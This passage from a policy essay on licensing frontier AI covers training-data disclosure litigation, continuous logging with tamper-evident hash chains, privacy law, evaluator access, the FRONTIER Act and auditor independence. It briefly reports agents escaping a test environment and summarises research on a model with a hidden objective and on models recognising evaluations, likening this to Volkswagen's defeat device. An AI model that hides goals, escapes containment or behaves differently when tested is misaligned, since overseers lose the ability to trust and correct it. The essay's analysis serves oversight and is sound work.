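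xAI lost its trade-secret argument for lack of detail. Bernal criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Hattingh had predicted this difficulty in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). A company can say that it filters its data without revealing its filtering method, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent harm.

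Hattingh thought xAI had a better point about timing. The law covers models released since 2022, and a company cannot undo a past release, so California cannot argue that the company accepted disclosure as a condition of doing business. But xAI had little reason to expect such a new industry to stay unregulated. Hattingh also suggested that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need with less harm to the company.

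The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, and the case before Bernal is on hold. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

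California should probably win on speech under *Sanchez*, which the court issued nine days before the hearing, because training data is part of a developer's own operations and the required summary is factual. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warned that xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. If courts agreed, many other disclosure laws would be in doubt, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts fear a damaging ruling even if xAI loses.

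### Drafting the conditions

A legislature can make a licence less vulnerable to these challenges, though not immune. It should link each demand to a particular risk and explain why a less intrusive demand would not be enough. This would help the licence meet the nexus and proportionality tests, and it would give the government the evidence that intermediate scrutiny requires.

Who writes the risk assessment also matters. If the statute makes the developer predict what its model might do, the developer can object that this is compelled speech. Having evaluators examine the model and write the prediction addresses that objection, because the opinion is then theirs. In *Sanchez*, the court named estimates by the state as a less burdensome alternative to making companies report on their suppliers. This approach puts trade secrets at greater risk because the evaluators have to see more. Confidentiality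 rules can reduce that risk, but no equally good measure can turn a compelled opinion into a factual disclosure.

Those rules should let developers keep trade secrets from the public but not from the regulator. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj called a safety valve. A licence that allowed the same redactions in the evaluators' copy would defeat the purpose of giving evaluators access. The EPA's approach after 1978 is a better model, because it published test results while protecting the methods behind the product.

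New conditions should apply to models that developers release after the law takes effect and, after a transition period, to models already on sale. *Monsanto* gives the government the most freedom when companies know the terms before they hand over information. Announcing the terms soon would also be sensible, while developers are still forming their expectations about secrecy.

The statute should set published criteria and a firm deadline for granting or refusing a permit, with expedited review by a judge. If the regulator missed the deadline, the developer could release its model, though the regulator could still seek an emergency court order to stop it. An understaffed regulator could therefore let a dangerous model through by default. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would reduce that risk but would be much easier to attack as a prior restraint.

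Finally, an AI statute should say that a ruling against one condition, such as a log field or a kind of inspection, leaves the others in force. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to the trial court to decide whether the rest could survive without the reports on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, California may also lose the reports that the appeals court found acceptable.

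## Continuous logging of AI systems

A statute that requires logging must specify what a company records, who keeps the records and who may read them. Storage is cheap, even for a very large service, but it is much harder to make sure the logs are complete and to protect the people whose conversations they contain.

### What a company could record

A developer could log several kinds of data each time someone uses a model:

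- Prompts and outputs: what the user typed and what the model answered.
- Tool calls: the actions a model takes through other software, such as running code or sending an email. With agents, these often show harm more directly than the text does.
- Account identity: the customer behind a request. An investigator needs it to connect requests spread over several weeks.
- Model version: which model and settings produced an answer. Without it, nobody can reliably reproduce a failure after an update.
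- Safety-filter triggers: each time an automatic filter flagged or blocked something.
- Internal use: the same records for the company's own staff and agents.

Legislators could easily overlook internal use, which a deployment licence would have to cover expressly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) warns that companies may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with expanded permissions, without outside regulators seeing any of it. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test. Internal logs also contain fewer customer conversations, so a regulator could ask for more detail with less intrusion on privacy.

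Developers already log a great deal. OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversation logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the company normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, and removes business customers' requests from its logs after 30 days. It never logs the text for customers on "zero data retention" terms. A licence condition would therefore mostly change how long developers keep logs and which customers can opt out.

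### Who keeps the logs

The simplest arrangement is for the company to keep the logs and produce them on request, as trucking firms do with driving records. But the company under investigation then controls the evidence. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other news organisations asked a judge to sanction OpenAI in a copyright case. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search the model's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are one side's allegations, but a regulator would also depend on the company to preserve and disclose the evidence.

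An independent custodian could hold the logs instead. The developer could not delete entries after sending them, and officials would still have to request the entries they wanted. But outside custody gives more people a chance to read or leak the conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent. Encryption would help if the custodian stored the logs and the developer held the key. But the developer could then make the logs unreadable by losing the key, so a court could hold a spare.

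A live feed sends data to the regulator as the system runs. Only a live feed might let officials notice an attack in progress without hearing about it from the developer. But it also gives the government all users' data before it suspects anyone, and the government has to secure this second copy. The developer can usually react faster because it controls the servers. A live feed therefore makes most sense for counts and alerts, with the text kept elsewhere.

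### Making tampering visible

A developer can keep its own logs and still make secret changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit hashes. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody could feasibly find a second input with the same hash.

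In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i-1) is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. Changing an entry therefore changes all the later hashes. Every few minutes the company sends its latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator or a custodian, who learns nothing about the entries from it.

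A toy hash function is enough to show the idea. Multiply the previous hash by 17, add the entry's number, and keep the last three digits. Start from h(0) = 100 and log an ordinary request (214), a safety-filter trigger (583) and a tool call (307):

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 214, request | 17 × 100 + 214 = 1,914 | 914 |
| 583, filter trigger | 17 × 914 + 583 = 16,121 | 121 |
| 307, tool call | 17 × 121 + 307 = 2,364 | 364 |

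The regulator receives the last hash, 364. If the company later deletes the filter trigger, the last hash becomes 845, or 091 if it rewrites the trigger as an ordinary request. Neither matches 364, so an inspector who recalculates the chain knows that someone altered the log. With this toy function, the company could hide the rewriting by also changing the tool call to 580, which brings the last hash back to 364, but with SHA-256 it is infeasible to find a change that restores the original hash.

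Now suppose the software never logged the filter trigger. The chain has two entries, the last hash is 845 from the start, and the regulator receives 845, so every check succeeds. An inspector also cannot tell from the hashes whether an entry was false when the company wrote it. The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent out a hash, and if it never sends one, it can recalculate the whole chain.

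Inspectors need evidence from outside the log to find missing entries. They can compare the number of entries with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as customers' bills, or with a cloud provider's records of computing use. The regulator can also send test requests from ordinary accounts and look for them in the log. If a company dropped 1% of entries at random, 500 test requests would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of exposing at least one gap. A company that dropped only embarrassing entries would be harder to catch, so some of the tests should set off the safety filters. Outsiders cannot test internal use this way, because they have no accounts on internal systems.

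If the chained log entries contained whole conversations, a company could not delete one at a user's request without breaking the chain. The company can instead store the text separately and chain only a hash of each conversation combined with a random number, which prevents anyone from identifying a short message by guessing. It can then delete the text and the random number and leave the chain intact.

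### What storage would cost

The estimates below are for a service that handles one billion requests a day. They assume four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), one kilobyte per request for details such as the time, account and filter results, and one uncompressed copy kept for 183 days. Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the company keeps | Per request | Per day | After six months | Monthly cost by then |
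|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | 32 bytes | 32 GB | 5.9 TB | about $120 |
| Details without text | 1 KB | 1 TB | 183 TB | about $3,700 |
| Details and 1,000 tokens of text | 5 KB | 5 TB | 915 TB | about $18,000 |
| Details and 100,000 tokens of text | 401 KB | 401 TB | 73,000 TB | about $1.5 million |

The last row represents agents, which often resend their whole history with every request. Storing only the new part each time would cut that figure sharply, while images and video would raise it. Backups and security would add to the cost, but a company with this much traffic could afford them.

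Reading the logs would cost far more than keeping them. A 1% sample would contain 10 million requests a day. Someone who read one a minute for eight hours would finish 480, so the regulator would need about 21,000 readers. In practice it would have to use software, probably another AI model, and find out how often that software missed something.

### Logging rules in Europe and Congress

The EU AI Act has three articles on logging, all for high-risk AI systems. They divide the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally:

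| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and check how it operates. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. The software firm Flux Point Studios advises companies to log only what these purposes require and to replace names with codes where possible. Articles 19 and 26 both require logs to be kept for at least six months, though data-protection law can override this (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated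 Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Neither article requires companies to send the government a continuous feed of their logs.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, enacted the Commission's proposed postponement, so the logging articles do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

These articles do not apply to general-purpose models as such. The Act regulates those models in a separate chapter, which has no equivalent of Article 12. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the tool's provider must meet the logging rules, but the model's developer does not have to unless it also provides the tool. The rules usually do not cover ordinary chatbot conversations or agents writing software.

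In the United States, Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill on shutdown powers, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry after the government issued an emergency order, but it would not require routine logging before then. If the company had already deleted the relevant logs under a 30-day policy, or had never made any, there would be none to preserve. The bill also counts it as an incident when a model conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism, but it does not require companies to have one.

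### Users' rights in their conversations

A business's customers have their own claim under the Fourth Amendment, separate from the business's right to resist inspection, which does not protect them. For decades that claim was weak. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that it will reach the government. On a broad reading of the doctrine, officials could collect every chatbot conversation from a developer without this counting as a search of any user.

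*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more about a person than bank slips do, and Carpenter had not really "shared" them, since nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them.

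The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list in two more steps and identified Okello Chatrie. An appeals court panel ruled that this was not a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily let Google record his location and police had taken only two hours of data.

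On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chatrie had switched the feature on, but that made no difference because nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice. The short period did not matter either. The Court left open whether the warrant was valid, so Chatrie may still lose.

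Chatbot conversations seem at least as private as a record of someone's movements. Users write them, reread them and can delete them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would have treated the location data as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and let users edit or delete it. A chatbot user could often make the same argument.

However, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), decided before *Chatrie*, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as the lawyer William Fallon noted. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy pointed out that banks and telephones were also indispensable when the Court decided *Miller* and *Smith*, so the new distinction is not very stable. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026)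 found no federal ruling on whether chatbot histories are protected. After *Chatrie*, courts will probably hold that they are.

A search can be lawful without a warrant if it is reasonable. A safety regulator could cite *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), in which the US Supreme Court let a school test its athletes for drugs without suspecting any of them. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients because the programme was designed to give police evidence. A regulator that wanted to read users' chats would therefore need strict limits on passing them to police. It could not justify reading them on the ground that the developer is in a closely regulated industry, because the users are not in that industry.

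A federal statute may be a more immediate obstacle. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits how the government obtains communications from the companies that store them. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) argues that the Act's warrant requirement covers chatbot conversations. If so, a state could not make a feed of their text a licence condition, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress could create an exception, but the exception would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

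### Scooter data in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has already made live data reporting a permit condition for companies that rent out electric scooters. Under a programme the city adopted in 2018, they had to send its transport department real-time location data for every scooter, as Gonzalez (2023) described in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep’t of Transp*. The data covered each ride's route and times but not the rider's name. Justin Sanchez, a regular rider, sued, arguing that the city could later work out who had gone where.

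The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022). The judges applied the third-party doctrine because riders had voluntarily given their location to the scooter company. They also considered the data much less private than phone location data, because a scooter typically goes to a new rider after each trip. The possibility that someone might later combine the data with other information did not make collecting it a search. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) noted that police might still need a warrant for a particular customer's records.

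*Chatrie* undermines the first reason, because scooter riders also share their location just by using an app. It may also weaken the second, because Google's first batch of data in that case was anonymous too and the Supreme Court did not exempt that stage from its holding, although police did eventually get names. The scooter case remains a useful precedent for a feed of events with no names or text, but it offers little support for a feed of conversations, in which people mention their own names, jobs and illnesses.

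### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a recognised legal basis for processing personal data. The company may process only as much data as its purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary for that purpose. A law that requires logging can provide the legal basis and override a user's request for deletion, but the law itself must be proportionate.

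The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about blanket retention. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that national laws could not impose general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. Those rules covered who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what people had said, so a duty to keep everyone's prompts would be much more intrusive.

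The EU Court of Justice has allowed general retention of communications data for a limited time where a state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security (*La Quadrature du Net*, 2020). A European logging rule would be legally safer if it covered only particular high-risk uses, or conversations that had already triggered a safety filter.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In 2025, a US court imposed a broad retention duty on OpenAI during *The New York Times*'s copyright case against the company. The *Times* and other newspapers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement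 Litigation*, ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The duty covered ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and many business customers. It did not affect customers on zero-retention terms, since OpenAI had no logs from them to preserve. OpenAI stored the data separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved. It did not have to keep logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, except those from certain accounts that the newspapers had identified.

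The plaintiffs then sought to read some of OpenAI's logs. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed. Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objection and its offer to find and produce only the relevant chats, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

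The case did not involve a safety regulator, but it shows that once logs exist, other people come to want them. A logging statute therefore needs limits on how else the logs can be used. Congress would probably have to set those limits, since a state cannot control what federal courts order companies to produce.

### The privacy objection and possible replies

People tell chatbots things that they would not tell a government official. EFF, a digital-rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and warns that people would be less willing to seek help from AI if their chats had no privacy protection. Stored chats can also leak from the company that keeps them, even if no official ever reads them. A strict logging condition could also rule out some of the best protections, such as keeping chat records only on users' own devices. Google moved its location records onto users' devices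 in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*.

Reading only a random sample of conversations would expose fewer people, but those in the sample would lose just as much privacy, and *Chatrie* rejected the idea that a small enough search is no search at all. Sampling is also bad at finding rare events. If 100 of a billion daily conversations involve serious weapons work and the regulator reads 0.1% of the total, it has about a 10% chance of seeing any of those 100 on a given day. After 30 days it would probably know that the problem existed, but it would have seen only about three of 3,000 cases.

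Aggregate reports protect users' privacy better. The company would report how often each filter had triggered, how many accounts it had suspended and how many times agents had tried to exceed their permissions. Very small counts might still identify an individual, so the company could omit or combine them. But the company decides what counts as a trigger, and attacks that the filters miss don't appear in the totals. The regulator would need outside evaluators to test the filters before it could trust the numbers.

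The regulator could also leave the text with the company and read it only with a court order, which is already workable for narrow requests. The Congressional Research Service described a 2025 case in which federal investigators knew that a suspect had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user. A judge needs some reason to grant such a request, and aggregate counts or an incident report could provide one. *Chatrie* also preserved the usual exception for emergencies.

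A licence condition that gave the regulator counts for routine supervision, and required a court order for the text of conversations, would be much better than one that required a live feed. But a court order is useless if the developer has already deleted the text, so a statute might require developers to keep ordinary conversations for 90 days and flagged ones for six months. This would still override some users' wish to delete their conversations. Hospitals and law firms with good reasons for zero retention could still have it if the developer checked who they were and recorded when their conversations triggered its filters, without keeping the text. The check is needed because people planning an attack would otherwise ask for zero retention too.

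## Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators would have to test a developer's safety filters and the model behind them before a regulator could rely on the developer's counts of blocked requests. How much they can learn depends on what the developer lets them use.

### Four levels of access

The lowest level of access is an ordinary account on the public product. An evaluator with an account can prove that a failure happens by getting a single usable answer to a request for weapon instructions. Showing that a failure does not happen is much harder. If 3,000 test requests produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. But that limit may not hold for attackers, who vary the wording until something works. A developer that suspends suspicious accounts may also lock out honest testers.

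Evaluators also cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could produce the dangerous information without its safeguards. At the second level of access, the developer turns off the filters outside the model and supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse. Evaluators can then measure what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. They still need the ordinary product to test whether the filters work.

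At the third level, evaluators can inspect and retrain the model's weights. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One team is a small sample, and the experiment did not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, but the result supports asking for more than query access.

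The fourth level is access to records and staff. Interviews can establish whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether managers overruled anyone who objected to a release. They are weak evidence of what the model can do, because employees may not know. But without this access, evaluators have to trust the company's account of its own conduct. When the non-profit evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's written assurances about how it had trained the model, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

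A licence should match evaluators' level of access to the safety claim they are testing. If a developer says that its model *cannot* help anyone make a biological weapon, evaluators need the unfiltered version. If it says that its safeguards would survive the theft of the model, they need the weights. If it says that it follows its own procedures, they need records and interviews.

### The FRONTIER Act

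The most detailed American proposal on evaluation access is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. AI agents escaped from their developer's test environment the same week, and a co-sponsor cited the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

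The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
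| Large | Over the past three years, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; get an annual audit; register |
| Very large | Over the past three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a start-up that had spent $10 billion without selling anything would have only the lowest tier's duties.

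In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. In the continuing assessment, the verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether that framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a vague test for an engineer to apply, because the verifier must compare, for example, faster drug research with a small chance of mass deaths.

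A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if it seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

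Developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on work, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

#### What verifiers could see

A very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access, on request, to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else reasonably necessary. This access would cover the company's internal use of models as well as public releases. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

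The bill clearly includes the records and interviews of the fourth level, but it doesn't mention weights or unfiltered models, so a developer could argue that its verifier did not reasonably need them. A good statute would name both and specify when a verifier may ask for them.

#### Reports and penalties

The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the recommended corrections, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the verifier's opinion to the government and publish the report with redactions.

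A verifier that concluded between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether another team could reproduce a result.

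Denying access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company just above the top tier's threshold, so these fines are much harder to ignore than New York's. The attorney general would have to sue to collect them, but the section on verification gives developers no procedure for contesting a request before the daily penalties begin. If courts treated a verifier as acting for the government, a developer would have a fair argument under *Patel* that it was owed such a procedure.

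The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, insurers might refuse to cover verifiers, but it leaves losing their licence as the main penalty for careless work.

### A licence for the verifier

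The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers but not developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement each year and pay a fee, much as in New York, and faces a penalty of $10,000 for each day without a filing. No official approves the filing, and a bad report from a verifier does not affect it. The bill therefore makes evaluation access a general legal duty rather than a licence condition.

The July text penalises a developer for failing to hire a verifier, give access or answer a report, but it sets no penalty for leaving the reported faults uncorrected. A developer could receive a damning assessment, submit a weak plan, receive a second opinion that the plan was inadequate, and lawfully carry on unless the danger was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, makes this complaint under the heading "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

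The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a related objection, that the bill lets AI companies decide for themselves whether the benefits of a high-risk model justify releasing it, although they have a strong incentive to say yes. ARI did credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment afterwards. A true deployment licence would address this objection by requiring a favourable assessment before release, but it would raise the prior-restraint problems of any system of advance permission.

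ARI also criticised the bill's effect on state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, and is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Mollenkamp reported that a discussion draft in June would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. The pre-emption in the July bill has no end date. If the federal verifiers proved ineffective, states could not respond by requiring audits of their own.

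### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Under the July bill, each very large developer would also choose its own verifier. There would be only a handful of such developers, so a verifier that lost one as a client could lose much of its income.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured what this kind of dependence does to auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant hired and paid its own. Over two years the researchers ran an experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual rules and randomly assigned the other 233 to a reformed system, which changed four things:

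- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' honesty or skill. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

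This is strong evidence against letting a developer pick and pay its evaluator, but it does not show which of the four changes produced the result. It also comes from a setting where engineers could measure the same chimney twice, whereas no instrument measures whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough. Repeat checks would work best on the parts of an AI evaluation that a second team can reproduce, such as how often a fixed set of attacks gets past a filter.

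The experiment suggests that, under a licence condition, the regulator should assign evaluators at random, pay them from a fee charged to all licence holders and have another team repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be less useful if only two or three organisations could do the work, because each would soon be assigned to the same developers again.

Trahan has moved towards this design. On 19 November 2026 her office released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions would guarantee evaluators access, have the government assign them to developers, and add corrective orders. Government assignment addresses the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, though how far depends on who pays the evaluators. Corrective orders would fill the largest gap in the July text, which would let a developer respond to a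 bad report with only a weak plan.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) criticised the July version of the bill for lacking truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. On the second point, the bill requires companies to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but the July text does not require routine operating logs.

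### Evaluation by governments

A government can avoid the problem of paid auditors by evaluating models itself. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks the same fine as one that fails to notify the Commission of its model.

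The Commission chooses its own experts, so the provider cannot choose a lenient one. But Article 92 allows the Commission to investigate without setting a timetable, so a model could stay on the market for years without an official evaluation. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

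American officials have no comparable power. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Those developers have sometimes given it more access than a licence might require. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another attack, they could have let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that it had given CAISI and its British counterpart unfiltered models and details of its safeguards, and that it restructured those safeguards after the testers found a way around them.

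These cases are the best argument for a voluntary system, because the developers shared sensitive details with people they trusted and acted quickly on the results. A company facing the loss of its licence might share only what the law required. However, a voluntary system covers only developers that agree to it, and they can withdraw when the results become embarrassing or a competitor is about to release something. A statute could keep some of the benefit by letting developers report flaws found in joint testing without penalty, provided they fixed them promptly.

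CAISI's budget also limits what it can do. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, puts the centre's appropriation at $15 million in June 2026. It also describes a proposal to authorise $100 million a year and pay technical experts above the normal civil-service scale. Also in June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A regulator that assigned evaluators and repeated their tests would need many of the same specialists.

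### Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

Even an honest evaluator with full access can get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the test. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure nitrogen oxide emissions from three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit in most conditions.

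Volkswagen's software used the steering angle, speed, running time and air pressure to detect whether a car was on a test stand, and ran the emission controls fully only during tests. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014, but California's regulator retested them the following May and found that they still polluted too much. The state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to certify the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained why. The company admitted to the software in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had it, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

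Researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions fraud by measuring its cars in ordinary use, and more laboratory testing of the same kind would not have exposed it. Volkswagen explained the results to regulators because it could not sell the next year's cars without their certificate. This case supports a deployment licence better than most arguments drawn from AI itself, since a regulator that could only impose fines would have had less leverage while the company was still denying wrongdoing.

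An AI model could cheat on an evaluation without anyone having programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people.

A licence condition should treat the company and the model separately. It should forbid the developer to identify evaluators' accounts or treat them differently, and make either grounds for suspending the licence. The regulator can help by letting evaluators buy some access anonymously, like any other customer.

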